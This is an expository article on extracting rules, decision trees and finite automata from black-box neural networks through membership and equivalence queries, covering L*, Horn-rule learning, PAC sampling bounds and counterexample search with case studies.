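# Simulating a black-box model's answers to queries when extracting rules and automata

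## How rules and automata are extracted by asking queries

The function a trained neural network computes is hard to work out from its parameters. Rule extraction is the task of describing that function in a form that people can read and other programs can analyse. The description may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between finitely many states. Many extraction algorithms treat the network as a black box, sending it inputs and building the description from its classifications. The network, or any other trained model used in its place, is called the target model, and the extraction algorithm is called the learner.

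A learner of this kind also needs some answers that no single run of the model can give. It may need so many of the answers a single run can give that running the model for each is too slow or expensive. Researchers therefore approximate these answers in several ways, from random testing to querying a cheaper model in place of the original.

### Why anyone wants rules in place of a network

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons for translating a trained network into a readable model. Doctors who use a diagnostic system want to inspect how it reaches its decisions before they rely on it. A readable model may also reveal an unnoticed regularity in the data or show that the input features were badly chosen. Craven argues that training a network first and then translating it can be better than training a readable model directly,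 because on some problems networks generalise better than decision trees or rule learners.

The same thesis gives a small example of such a translation. A one-layer network takes five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, multiplies them by the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, adds up the results, subtracts 9, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. Three rules describe it completely. The output is 1 if x1, x2 and x3 all hold, if x1 and x2 hold and x5 does not, or if x1 and x3 hold and x5 does not. Anyone can check these rules by hand for a network this small, but nobody can do so for one with hundreds of weights and hidden layers.

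The natural description of a model that reads strings is an automaton, which is useful for analysis as well as readable. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that automata, unlike neural networks, allow modular analysis through product constructions. For example, if one automaton describes the strings a model accepts and another describes the strings it should never accept, a standard construction combines them into a third that accepts exactly the strings common to both. A simple search of the third automaton shows whether there are any such strings, even when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Rules can have a similar advantage. Persia and Ozaki (2022), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, chose Horn rules, a restricted kind of if-then rule, partly because programs can reason with them in polynomial time.

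An extracted description is useful only if it matches the model. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs from a stated distribution on which the two agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy in that the description should reproduce the model's errors. If the network misclassifies a patient, the extracted rules should misclassify that patient in the same way.

### From searching for rules to learning them

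Early extraction methods searched through candidate rules and tested each one against the network. Craven explains that the number of candidates makes this difficult. Each of n yes/no features can appear in a rule's conditions, appear there negated, or be absent, so there are 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for twenty features. Some researchers limited the number of conditions per rule, but this meant missing long rules or accepting ones that were too general. Others wrote rules for each hidden unit separately, which works if the units behave roughly like on/off switches, but in many trained networks they do not.

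Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a problem of learning the network's behaviour rather than a search problem. Ordinary machine learning is limited to the labelled examples available, but anyone who holds a trained network can label any input by running the network on it. Craven and Shavlik used such queries to extract conjunctive rules, in which every condition must hold, and M-of-N rules, in which at least M of N conditions must hold. In their experiments, the method was more efficient than the conventional search.

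A year later, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, which produces a decision tree in the same way. Ordinary tree-building algorithms have little data near the bottom of the tree because few training examples reach it. TREPAN generates extra inputs that reach a given branch and has the network label them. According to Craven's thesis, TREPAN interacts with the network only by asking it to classify inputs, so it works on any classifier.

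### Exact learning

The theory of learning by asking questions already existed. Angluin gave the L* algorithm for learning finite automata in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) and set out the general framework of exact learning in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In this framework, a learner tries to describe an unknown set of inputs, which in extraction is the set that the target model accepts. The learner knows what kind of description it is looking for and must halt with one that matches the set exactly. It gets its information from an oracle, or teacher, that answers fixed kinds of question. Bshouty (2013), in *Exact Learning from Membership Queries*, lists interpolation, active learning and functional verification among the other names for this sort of problem.

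The most important queries for extraction are membership queries and equivalence queries. A membership query checks whether a single input belongs to the set being learned, which means checking how the target model classifies it. An equivalence query checks whether the learner's current hypothesis, a complete automaton or rule set, agrees with the target on every input. If they disagree, the oracle returns an input on which they differ, called a counterexample. Angluin calls an oracle that answers both kinds of query a "minimally adequate teacher".

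The framework allows the oracle to return any counterexample, and a correct learner has to succeed with whichever one it gets. This makes a substitute oracle easier to build, because it can return any genuine counterexample and does not have to find the shortest or most typical one.

Finding a counterexample can be hard, though. Take an automaton that accepts a single binary string of length n and rejects everything else. It needs only n + 2 states. Angluin proved that if equivalence queries return only yes or no, any learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, even with membership queries, because each wrong guess eliminates just one string. For n = 20, that means 1,048,575 queries to identify an automaton of 22 states. The problem is easy if the oracle returns counterexamples, because the first hypothesis of L* rejects every string, so the only possible counterexample is the accepted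 string. Much of the power of exact learning therefore comes from the oracle's ability to produce rare inputs, which a simulated oracle has to find itself.

### How L* learns an automaton

L* learns deterministic finite automata, or DFAs. A DFA has finitely many states, one of which is the start state. For each state and each letter there is exactly one next state, and the DFA accepts a string if reading it from the start state ends in a state marked as accepting. The sets of strings that DFAs can recognise are the regular languages.

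L* relies on the fact that two strings lead to the same state of the smallest possible DFA if adding the same ending to both always gives two accepted strings or two rejected ones. The learner cannot try every ending, so it keeps a short list and adds to it when necessary. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a version in which the endings on this list are "test words" and the strings that stand for the states found so far are "access words".

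The learner records the answers to its queries in an observation table. The table has a row for each access word and for each access word plus one letter, and a column for each test word. Each entry is 1 if the target accepts the row's string followed by the column's string, and 0 otherwise. *Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) defines the table formally using a set S of row strings that contains every prefix of its members, a set E of column strings that contains every suffix of its members, and a map T that fills in the entries.

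Suppose the target model accepts the strings over the letters a and b that contain an even number of a's. Write ε for the empty string. The learner starts with ε as its only access word and its only test word, and goes through these steps:

1. It asks about ε. Zero is even, so the answer is yes.
2. It asks about the one-letter extensions a and b. The string b gets yes, so on the evidence of the single test word it belongs to the same state as ε. The string a gets no, and no access word has that row. The table is not "closed": reading an a from the start leads to a state that the learner has no name for.
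3. It makes a an access word and asks about the extensions aa and ab. The answers are yes and no. Both rows match an access word, so the table is now closed.

| String | Role in the table | Entry for test word ε | Matching state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | access word | 1 | ε |
| a | access word | 0 | a |
| b | extension of ε | 1 | ε |
| aa | extension of a | 1 | ε |
| ab | extension of a | 0 | a |

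A closed table translates directly into a hypothesis, which here has two states, ε and a. ε is the start state and the only accepting state. The letter a moves the machine from either state to the other, and the letter b leaves it where it is. This is the correct DFA, and the learner has found it with five membership queries.

The learner's hypothesis is correct, but the five strings it has tested don't prove that. None is longer than two letters, and a target that departed from the pattern only at length 50 would have produced the same table. The equivalence query has to rule out that possibility. An ideal oracle answers yes, and the learner stops.

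The lecture notes use a slightly harder language to show what happens when the oracle rejects a hypothesis. The target accepts strings in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. It rejects ε, a and b, so the first closed table has one state and the hypothesis rejects everything. The oracle returns the counterexample bbb. The hypothesis treats b as equivalent to ε, so the learner replaces the first b of bbb with ε and queries bb. The target rejects bb but accepts bbb, so b and ε lead to different states, and the ending bb separates them. The learner adds b to its access words and bb to its test words.

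The general procedure works the same way on counterexamples of any length. The learner replaces a prefix of the counterexample with the access word of the state that the hypothesis reaches after that prefix, and asks about the resulting string. With an empty prefix, the answer is the target's true answer for the counterexample; with the whole string as the prefix, it is the opposite. The answer therefore flips somewhere in between, and a binary search finds where, using roughly log m membership queries for a counterexample of length m. The flip gives one new state and one new test word. In the remainder-3 example, the second hypothesis also rejects everything, so bbb is again a counterexample, and the third hypothesis, with four states, is correct.

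Every counterexample adds at least one state to the learner's DFA, which never has more states than the smallest correct DFA. If the smallest correct DFA has m states, L* makes at most m equivalence queries. According to the lecture notes, filling the table takes at most m²(1 + k) membership queries for an alphabet of k letters, and processing counterexamples of length up to n takes at most m log n more. For the even-number-of-a's language, the bound for filling the table is 12 queries, and the learner used five.

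These guarantees assume that the target is a regular language, which has been proved for some models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* cites a proof that a restricted type of transformer, whose attention picks out a single position, recognises exactly the star-free languages, a subclass of the regular languages. Current language models use soft attention and produce probabilities, so for them the paper uses weighted finite automata (WFAs), finite-state machines that assign each string a real number instead of a yes or no. An arbitrary trained network may have no exactly equivalent DFA, in which case even a perfect oracle would keep returning counterexamples and the hypothesis would keep growing.

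### How the Horn algorithm learns rules

A Horn rule has the form "if all of these conditions hold, then this conclusion holds". One of Persia and Ozaki's examples is "if horse and wings, then pegasus". The conclusion may also be "false", which means that the conditions never all hold at once. The conditions cannot be negated, so two of the three rules for the five-input network above are not Horn rules. To express negated conditions, Persia and Ozaki add a variable for the negation of each original one, which doubles the number of variables.

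Angluin, Frazier and Pitt (1992), in *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses*, gave the standard algorithm for learning such rules. An input is now an assignment of true or false to every variable, and a negative example is an assignment that the target rejects. A negative example must break some rule, so the variables true in it include all of that rule's conditions, usually along with irrelevant ones. To remove the irrelevant variables, the learner intersects two negative examples, keeping only the variables true in both, and uses a membership query to check that the target still rejects the result. For example, if the rule is that a horse with wings is a pegasus, {horse, wings, white} and {horse, wings, old} are both negative because pegasus is false in each. Their intersection, {horse, wings}, is also negative and contains exactly the rule's conditions. The learner then proposes every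 conclusion that is false in this example, here pegasus, white, old and "false" itself, and deletes the wrong ones when it receives positive counterexamples. If the target accepts {horse, wings, pegasus}, only the conclusion pegasus remains.

For a target with m rules over n variables, the faster version of this algorithm makes on the order of mn equivalence queries and m²n membership queries. Angluin and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all Horn rule sets using only one of these two kinds of query.

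Applying the algorithm to neural networks raises a problem like the one with irregular languages. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* that a network is very unlikely to behave exactly like a set of Horn rules, and that the classic algorithm may then never stop. For example, a target that requires "p or q" accepts {p} and {q} but rejects the empty assignment, and no Horn rule can exclude the empty assignment without also excluding {p} or {q}. The learner proposes rules that exclude the empty assignment, positive counterexamples delete them, and the learner receives the empty assignment as a negative counterexample again. Blum and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it always terminates and returns the strongest set of Horn rules that the target obeys, though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

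### Where the cost lies

A membership query to a trained model is one call to the model. Sometimes the query also requires translation. Blum and colleagues, working with BERT-family language models, had to turn each assignment into natural-language text and then convert the model's response back into a yes or no. Even with this step, a single query takes little computation, but the large number of queries is a problem.

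Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, report that L* made 226,043 membership queries for an artificial target automaton with 208 states and 4,373,192 for one with 952 states. The number of states rises by a factor of 4.6 and the number of queries by a factor of 19, which is fairly close to the square that the theoretical bound suggests. Because the targets were automata and not neural networks, each answer took almost no time. If each answer required a model call of a tenth of a second, and the calls ran one after another, the smaller job would take about six hours and the larger one about five days.

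The same two runs needed far fewer equivalence queries, 84 and 220. But a call to the network cannot answer an equivalence query, because the call gives the output for one input and the query covers every possible input. String models have infinitely many inputs. For models with a fixed number of yes/no inputs, the check is finite in principle, but Persia and Ozaki's medical data set had 204 variables after the doubling, which gives about 10⁶¹ complete assignments. Fica and Otop point out that whether a program is equivalent to an automaton is undecidable in general, and that practical applications of automata learning have only approximated the answer.

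Approximating equivalence queries can account for most of the computation, since each simulated query may require a great many model calls. Persia and Ozaki capped their learner at 100 equivalence queries, and the run took around 60 hours on a single machine, or a little over half an hour per equivalence query, including the membership queries in between.

A "no" answer to an equivalence query is also easier to check than a "yes", because it comes with a counterexample that one call to the model can confirm or refute. A "yes" comes with no such evidence, so if a substitute oracle answers "yes" too early, the learner halts with a wrong automaton and no step of the algorithm detects the error.

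### Two meanings of simulation

The literature uses "simulate" for two different things. Persia and Ozaki simulate the ideal oracle of Angluin's theory by calling the network. For a membership query, they run the classifier on the input. For an equivalence query, they generate random inputs, have the network classify them, and look for one that the hypothesis classifies differently. Angluin suggested this kind of random testing in 1988 for cases where the teacher is a human expert, who could hardly be expected to judge a whole hypothesis correctly.

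One can also simulate the target model itself, so that membership queries can be answered without calling it. Fica and Otop, for example, place a filter between the learner and the oracle. The filter infers answers from earlier ones where it can and passes the remaining queries to the oracle. A small model trained to imitate a large one could be used in the same position.

The difference matters because it determines where errors enter. A procedure that imitates the oracle by calling the model gets every individual classification from the model itself, but it may be wrong when it generalizes from the inputs it tried to all the others. A procedure that imitates the model may put a false entry in the observation table, and the learner then builds states and transitions on that entry as if it were the model's own behaviour.

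A simulator is any procedure that answers a query without putting that question to the target model. Passing a membership query directly to the model is therefore not simulation, but answering "yes" to an equivalence query on the basis of a random sample is. L* and the Horn algorithm receive only the answers, not their source, so one can swap simulators without changing the learner. Simulators use four main mechanisms.

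| Mechanism | Query it answers | Needs the network's internals? | What its correctness depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing random inputs | Equivalence | No | Enough samples, from a distribution that resembles the inputs of interest |
| Search guided by the network's internal states | Equivalence | Yes | How well the grouping of internal states matches the network's behaviour |
| Deduction from earlier answers and known properties | Membership, and some equivalence queries | No | Whether the assumed properties really hold for the target model |
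| A cheaper model in place of the target | Membership, and the test inputs behind an equivalence query | No | How often the two models agree on the inputs the learner asks about |

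## Answering equivalence queries by testing random inputs

The random testing described above is the simplest substitute for an equivalence oracle. The simulator draws inputs from a probability distribution and returns the first one on which the model and the hypothesis disagree. If they agree on the whole sample, it answers "equivalent" and the learner stops.

Angluin showed that this substitution turns any exact learner that uses equivalence queries into a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learner. With probability at least 1 − δ, the PAC learner's final hypothesis disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution, where ε is an error rate, not the empty string. The guarantee needs δ because the sample may be unlucky, and ε because the test can miss rare disagreements.

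### How many inputs to test

Suppose a hypothesis disagrees with the target on more than a fraction ε of the distribution. A single random input fails to reveal the disagreement with probability less than 1 − ε, and q independent inputs all fail with probability less than (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq). With ε = 0.01 and 300 inputs, the bound is about 5%.

That would do for one query, but a learner may propose dozens of hypotheses, and each wrong one has a chance of passing by luck. One false "equivalent" is enough to end the run with a bad result. Angluin therefore allows the i-th query a failure probability of only δ/2^i. These allowances (δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on) never add up to more than δ, however many queries the learner makes. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2^i and solving for q gives the sample size for the i-th query:

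q = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 inputs, the tenth 993 and the hundredth 7,232. Each query needs about 69 more inputs than the one before. Testing 100 queries would take at most about 380,000 model calls, and usually fewer, because a test can stop at the first disagreement.

Raising confidence requires fewer extra inputs than raising accuracy. With ε at 1%, cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds 230 inputs to each query, while cutting ε to 0.1% makes every sample ten times as large.

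The formula does not depend on the number of states in the target or on the kind of rule the learner is looking for, because the learner produces each hypothesis before the simulator draws the sample that tests it. The simulator therefore has to draw a new sample for every query. The guarantee also requires the run to end with an "equivalent" answer. If someone stops the learner early, its last hypothesis has not passed any test.

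### Bounds that depend on the hypothesis class

Many learning algorithms draw one sample and then look for a hypothesis that fits it. The sample must be large enough to rule out every bad hypothesis in the class, since the algorithm might pick any that fits. For a class of |H| hypotheses, the probability that some bad one fits m inputs is at most |H|e^(−εm). This bound is at most δ when m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

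Persia and Ozaki used a bound of this kind, with base-2 logarithms, to choose the number of inputs in each test for their Horn rule learner. The number of Horn rule sets over n variables is roughly 2 raised to the number of ways of choosing n/2 variables out of n. For their 204 variables, that exponent is about 10⁶⁰, and the sample size is proportional to it, so no computer could test enough inputs. They replaced the exponent with 204^2.1, or about 70,800, a figure they did not derive from the theory. Each test then uses about 70,800/ε inputs.

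Because they drew a new sample for each query, Angluin's formula would have given the same guarantee with far fewer inputs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires 724 inputs at the hundredth query, while their formula requires about 708,000. But their data also gave them a practical reason to want large samples.

### Rules from a liver-cancer classifier

The data describe 165 patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer, of whom 102 survived for a year after diagnosis. Each record has 49 features, and about a tenth of the values are missing. Persia and Ozaki divided each of the 26 numerical features into low, middle and high ranges. These ranges, the 23 yes/no features and the survival outcome give 102 variables, or 204 with their negations. Each variable in an input can be true, false or unknown.

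Persia and Ozaki turned each patient record into a Horn rule, generated random inputs, and labelled each input according to whether it satisfied all of these reference rules. They trained the network on the labelled inputs rather than on the records themselves. After trying 4,080 network configurations on a balanced set of 400 examples, they chose one with 96% accuracy. Because the training labels came from the reference rules, they could compare the extracted rules with those rules as well as with the network.

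The network accepts most random inputs, so a hypothesis with no rules, which accepts everything, usually agrees with it. When the samples were too small, the test found no counterexample and the learner stopped with few rules or none. The PAC criterion allows this outcome. If the network rejects less than a fraction ε of random inputs, an empty rule set is approximately correct, though it is useless as a description.

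The 60-hour run mentioned earlier used the larger samples and stopped at its limit of 100 equivalence queries. Persia and Ozaki also took about 120 hours to extract a decision tree from the same network, using the same kind of random test to find the tree's errors. They then compared the classifications on another set of inputs, twice as large as the sample for one query.

| Pair compared | Inputs classified differently |
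|---|---|
| Reference rules and extracted rules | 9.2% |
| Reference rules and network | 6.0% |
| Extracted rules and network | 5.8% |
| Reference rules and decision tree | 8.4% |

The network disagrees with the extracted rules on 5.8% of inputs, so the extracted rules have a fidelity of 94.2%. The network disagrees with the reference rules on 6.0% of inputs, and the two sets of rules disagree with each other on 9.2%. Because every classification is a yes or a no, the two sets of rules agree wherever the network differs from both. This happens on 1.3% of inputs, which is half the amount by which the sum of 5.8 and 6.0 exceeds 9.2. On the other 4.7% of inputs where the network differs from the reference rules, the extracted rules make the same mistake, so they reproduce almost four-fifths of the network's errors.

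The experiment gives less information about whether Horn rules are better than a tree. The tree was slightly closer to the reference rules, and Persia and Ozaki do not report how often the tree disagreed with the network. They also do not report the score of an empty rule set, which may have been high. Many of the extracted rules are hard to read, with around 40 conditions each, although 20 of these long rules match reference rules exactly. The result has no PAC guarantee because the learner stopped at its query limit.

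### Horn envelopes of language models

The liver-cancer network learned from labels produced by Horn rules, but a language model does not, and its behaviour may not fit any set of Horn rules. The assignments that a set of Horn rules accepts are closed under intersection, meaning that if the rules accept two assignments, they also accept the one in which only the variables true in both are true. The "p or q" target described earlier violates this, so the classical algorithm may never stop on it.

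Blum and colleagues solved this with a learner that stores the accepted inputs it receives. If a rejected input x is the intersection of stored inputs, no Horn rule consistent with them can exclude x. The learner then excludes x with a special rule requiring that if everything in x holds, at least one other variable must hold too. Only x breaks this rule, so the hypothesis now classifies x correctly and the oracle cannot return it again. At the end, the learner discards the special rules and returns the Horn rules, which form the Horn envelope of the model.

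The number of queries depends on k, the number of rejected inputs that no Horn rule can exclude. For n variables and an envelope of r rules, Blum and colleagues prove that the method needs at most (2n + 1)(r + k) equivalence queries and (n + 1)(r + k)² membership queries. With k = 0, these bounds grow at the same rate as those of the classical algorithm. But if a target over 26 variables has "p or q" as its only requirement, k is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. The method is therefore efficient only for models that nearly fit a set of Horn rules.

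Blum and colleagues applied the approach to four BERT-type language models, which predict a missing word in a sentence. The 26 variables represented five birth periods, nine places, ten occupations and two genders. To answer a membership query, they built a sentence such as "... was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer" and checked whether the pronoun the model rated more likely matched the gender in the query. For a male nurse born in Europe in 1905, for example, one model gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7%, so the answer was no.

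They ran each extraction ten times, with limits of 50, 100 and 200 equivalence queries. At 200 queries, five rules appeared in every run for all four models. Four exclude women from being priests, mathematicians, footballers or bankers, and the fifth excludes men from being nurses. These rules agree with what Blum and colleagues found by measuring the models' pronoun probabilities directly.

Some of the other rules may be partly due to the sampling. Two rules extracted from BERT-large, that a male fashion designer was born before 1875 and that he was born in the Americas, each appeared in eight of ten runs. The learner keeps as conclusions everything that the relevant accepted inputs have in common. If random testing finds only one accepted male fashion designer, his period and place of birth both become rules, though more accepted examples could remove them.

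For the smaller models, a run took about three hours with 100 equivalence queries and more than twelve with 200. But the template can produce only 660 different sentences, even counting unknown values, so running a model once on each would have been enough to answer every equivalence query exactly. The experiment is better seen as a demonstration of the method, since it did not need random testing.

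### Decision trees with a PAC guarantee

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point out that the Horn experiment had no PAC guarantee because it limited equivalence queries. They applied an algorithm called TREPAC to the same four models. TREPAC draws a single sample of m inputs, has the model label them, and grows a decision tree from the labels. At each step it chooses the question that best separates the two classes. It stops when the tree misclassifies at most k of the m inputs, reaches a size limit, or has no branches left worth splitting.

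Since the algorithm fits the tree to the sample, the sample size has to depend on the number of possible trees. Ozaki and colleagues require m to be at least k/ε and also at least

(1/ε)[ln(|H|(k + 1)ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree then disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This requires that the draws be independent and come from one distribution, that the class of trees be finite, and that the finished tree misclassify at most k of the sampled inputs. Ozaki and colleagues also assume that some tree in the class matches the model exactly. The guarantee applies to inputs from whichever distribution generated the sample.

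When k = 0, the formula should reduce to the standard bound (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), but an extra factor of ε inside the logarithm makes it smaller by (1/ε) ln(1/ε). The proof uses the inequality ε ≥ ε^j, which fails for j = 0. At the ε = 0.2 used in the experiments, the shortfall is only eight inputs, and a direct calculation of the failure probability shows that the k = 0 samples are still large enough. At ε = 0.01 the shortfall would be about 460 inputs, so the standard bound is safer.

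With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the samples ranged from 124 inputs, for a tree with three questions and no errors allowed, to 546, for a tree with 18 questions and up to 15 errors. This version of the template had eight occupations and no unknown values, so it could produce only 360 sentences. In six of the 16 settings, the sample was larger than the complete set of sentences. The tolerance is also loose enough that, if all sentences are equally likely, a tree could get 72 of the 360 wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

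The results agree with those of the Horn experiment. Occupation mattered most in the trees, and the most frequent rule was that nurses are female. Labelling the samples took about 85 to 510 seconds, and building the trees took almost no time.

### Using the hypothesis to choose the tests

Random strings can be a poor way to test an automaton. If one of its states can be reached only through a particular sequence of ten symbols from an alphabet of 16, a random string starts with that sequence about once in a trillion tries. Conformance testing, a technique from software engineering, uses the hypothesis to construct better tests. A typical test follows a known path to one of the hypothesis's states, takes some further steps, and adds an ending that would expose a wrong state. The target model still labels every test string, so any counterexample is real.

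*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues) combines this kind of testing with automata learning. The approach won the 2023 TAYSIR competition, in which teams had to extract simpler models from trained networks. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 40 teams registered but only seven submitted a model. The organisers judged entries on simplicity and on how closely they matched the networks. Participants could inspect the networks' internal states, but the winners used only inputs and outputs.

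*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, by Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), describes the competition's winning entry. They extracted automata with two to nine states for five of the eleven classification networks. The two-state automaton describes the only transformer in that group. They added the competition's validation strings to their tests, so the inputs came both from the hypothesis and from data like those used for scoring.

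An 18-state automaton extracted from another of the networks had an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden test data. Finding one disagreement by drawing strings from the same distribution would take about 500,000 tries on average. Stronger conformance testing nevertheless found many counterexamples, and the hypothesis grew substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a regular language from its training data but did not follow it on every string. The 18-state automaton describes the network well on the competition data but poorly on unusual strings.

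However, better tests cannot make a network regular. For one network, Muškardin and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.12% with 200 states, and using 7,708 states reduced it only to 0.075%. For another, trained to recognise enzymes from protein sequences, the learner kept finding counterexamples without becoming more accurate. In such cases, they stopped the learner after a set number of rounds.

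The second part of the competition used language models, which output probabilities. Muškardin and colleagues sorted the observed outputs into 10 to 200 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol. The learner could then build automata that output an interval in each state. All of these automata had a mean squared error of at most one in a million.

### Testing models of nested languages

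A DFA cannot check that brackets balance to unlimited depth, because it would need a new state for each level. Visibly pushdown grammars can describe such nested languages. Algorithms for learning them represent each string as a tree, with matching brackets joined. An existing algorithm, VPL*, tested equivalence by searching the internal states of a recurrent network. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) replaced that test with random sampling of trees, using Angluin's sample size for the i-th query. The new version needs only yes/no answers from the model, so it also works on transformers.

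VPL* answers some membership queries without calling the model. If a tree corresponds to a badly formed string, such as one with an unclosed bracket, VPL* assumes that the model rejects the string and answers "no". The equivalence test uses the same answers, so random sampling cannot detect cases where the model accepts such a string.

da Silva and Yovine tried this on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. VPL* extracted a two-rule grammar for exactly that language. During the run, they separately sent the transformer 78 badly formed strings for which VPL* had assumed a "no", and it accepted 33 of them. When they gave the learner the transformer's real answers for such strings, it went on to ask about 12,001 of them, and the transformer accepted 9,535. The resulting automaton had 53 states instead of two.

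These counts show that the two-rule grammar leaves out a large part of the transformer's behaviour. They can't be used to estimate how often the transformer accepts badly formed strings in general, since the learner chose which ones to ask about. The PAC guarantee in the first run applied to a mixture of the transformer's answers and assumed ones. The assumption did no harm on 15 artificial targets that really were nested languages, because none of the 24,228 badly formed strings checked was accepted.

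### Errors that random tests miss

The guarantee allows errors on up to a fraction ε of the distribution, and these errors can form a pattern. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network on strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, L* produced an automaton that returned to its start state after a misplaced digit instead of rejecting the string. The mistake affected 24 of 8,928 test strings, or about 0.27%. If such strings were equally common among the inputs used for equivalence queries, a sample of 369 would contain none of them 37% of the time.

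Zuurmond then repeated the extraction 200 times. In 119 runs (59.5%), the automaton matched the original language exactly. However, the network itself got 38 of the test strings wrong, and a faithful description would include those errors. Only five of the 200 automata reproduced any of them. Extraction with random tests mostly recovered the language the network was supposed to learn and missed where the network departed from it.

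Zuurmond reports that with δ reduced to 0.01, the misplaced-digit error disappeared from all runs, and eight automata included a mistake made by the network. The change adds only 161 inputs to each query, which seems too few to explain such a large improvement, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

Random testing can also miss errors on long strings. Zuurmond also trained a network on even-length palindromes, which no DFA can recognise in full. L* stopped after 96 simulated equivalence queries, the last of which used 6,954 inputs. The automata from these experiments were generally right about short strings but rejected most long ones. A random 20-letter string of a's and b's has a one in 1,024 chance of being a palindrome, and at 40 letters the chance is about one in a million. An automaton that rejects every long string is therefore almost always right on random ones. Zuurmond noticed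 the failure because the separate test set contained equal numbers of palindromes and non-palindromes at each length.

### Choosing the distribution

One reply to the objection about rare strings is to draw test inputs from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use, since the PAC argument works for any distribution, not just the uniform one. Any errors the test misses will then be rare in use as well. This is a good reply for someone who wants to know how a model behaves on ordinary inputs.

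Mixing ordinary and unusual test inputs also helps with rare classes. Suppose half of the test inputs come from ordinary use and half from a generator of unusual cases, such as long strings or patients whom the network is likely to reject. An overall error rate of at most 1% then means an error rate of at most 2% on each half. Persia and Ozaki used this kind of oversampling to balance their training data. Using it for the test inputs too would have made it harder for an empty rule set to pass their equivalence tests. However, building the generator requires knowing which unusual cases matter.

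The reply is weaker when conditions change after the extraction, or when an attacker chooses the inputs. It also does not provide the certainty people often want from an automaton. Suppose the extracted automaton accepts no string from a forbidden set. The model and the automaton then disagree on every forbidden string the model accepts, so the guarantee limits the total probability of such strings to ε. The model may still accept some of them, and even one may matter in a safety check.

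Even with a well-chosen distribution, rare disagreements take many draws to find. A disagreement with probability p takes 1/p draws on average, and p tends to fall as the learner corrects its hypothesis. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) note that random sampling can be slow once the hypothesis resembles the network, and they use the network's internal states to guide the search instead.

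## Using the network's internal states to search for counterexamples

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, and it classifies the string using only the last hidden state. If two strings lead to the same hidden state, adding the same symbols to both will always produce the same classification. If the hidden states are merely close, this will probably hold for most added symbols. Unlike random testing, a program that reads hidden states can therefore skip strings that lead to the same or similar states as strings it has already tried.

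This search requires more than black-box access, because the program has to read the hidden state after every symbol. The model must also have something that functions as a state, which an RNN has by design and a transformer does not.

### Comparing two automata for one network

Hidden states vary continuously, so an RNN resembles an automaton with infinitely many states. Dividing the space of hidden states into finitely many regions gives a finite automaton with one state per region. To find the transitions from a region, the program takes the first hidden state it reached there, tries each letter from that state, and records which region the network moves to. Weiss and colleagues call the resulting automaton an abstraction of the network.

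In 1996, Omlin and Giles extracted automata by dividing the space of hidden states into regions with a fixed grid, which cut the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per number, a hidden state of 50 numbers gives 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. Weiss and colleagues instead start with a single region and split it only when they have evidence that it is too coarse.

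To answer an equivalence query, the method compares the abstraction with L*'s hypothesis. Both approximate the same network, so if they differ, at least one is wrong. The search goes through both automata in parallel, shortest strings first, recording which hypothesis state goes with which region and looking for two kinds of conflict.

A classification conflict occurs when the search reaches a string that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. The search returns that string to the learner as a counterexample.

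A clustering conflict occurs when two strings x and y lead the network into the same region but the hypothesis to different states. L* always builds the smallest automaton that fits its table, so for some ending z, the hypothesis accepts one of xz and yz and rejects the other, while the abstraction classifies both the same way. The search runs the network on xz and yz to find out which automaton is wrong. If the hypothesis misclassifies either string, that string is a counterexample. If the hypothesis is right about both, the region contains hidden states that the network treats differently, so the search splits the region and starts again.

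Suppose the language is the set of strings with an even number of a's, L* has proposed the correct two-state automaton, and the abstraction still has one region. The empty string and the string a both lead to that region, but they lead to different states in the hypothesis. One of these states accepts and the other rejects, so the search can compare the two strings on the network without adding an ending. Like the hypothesis, the network accepts the empty string and rejects a, so the search splits the region. If the new boundary separates the even strings from the odd ones, the next pass finds no conflict and the search answers "equivalent".

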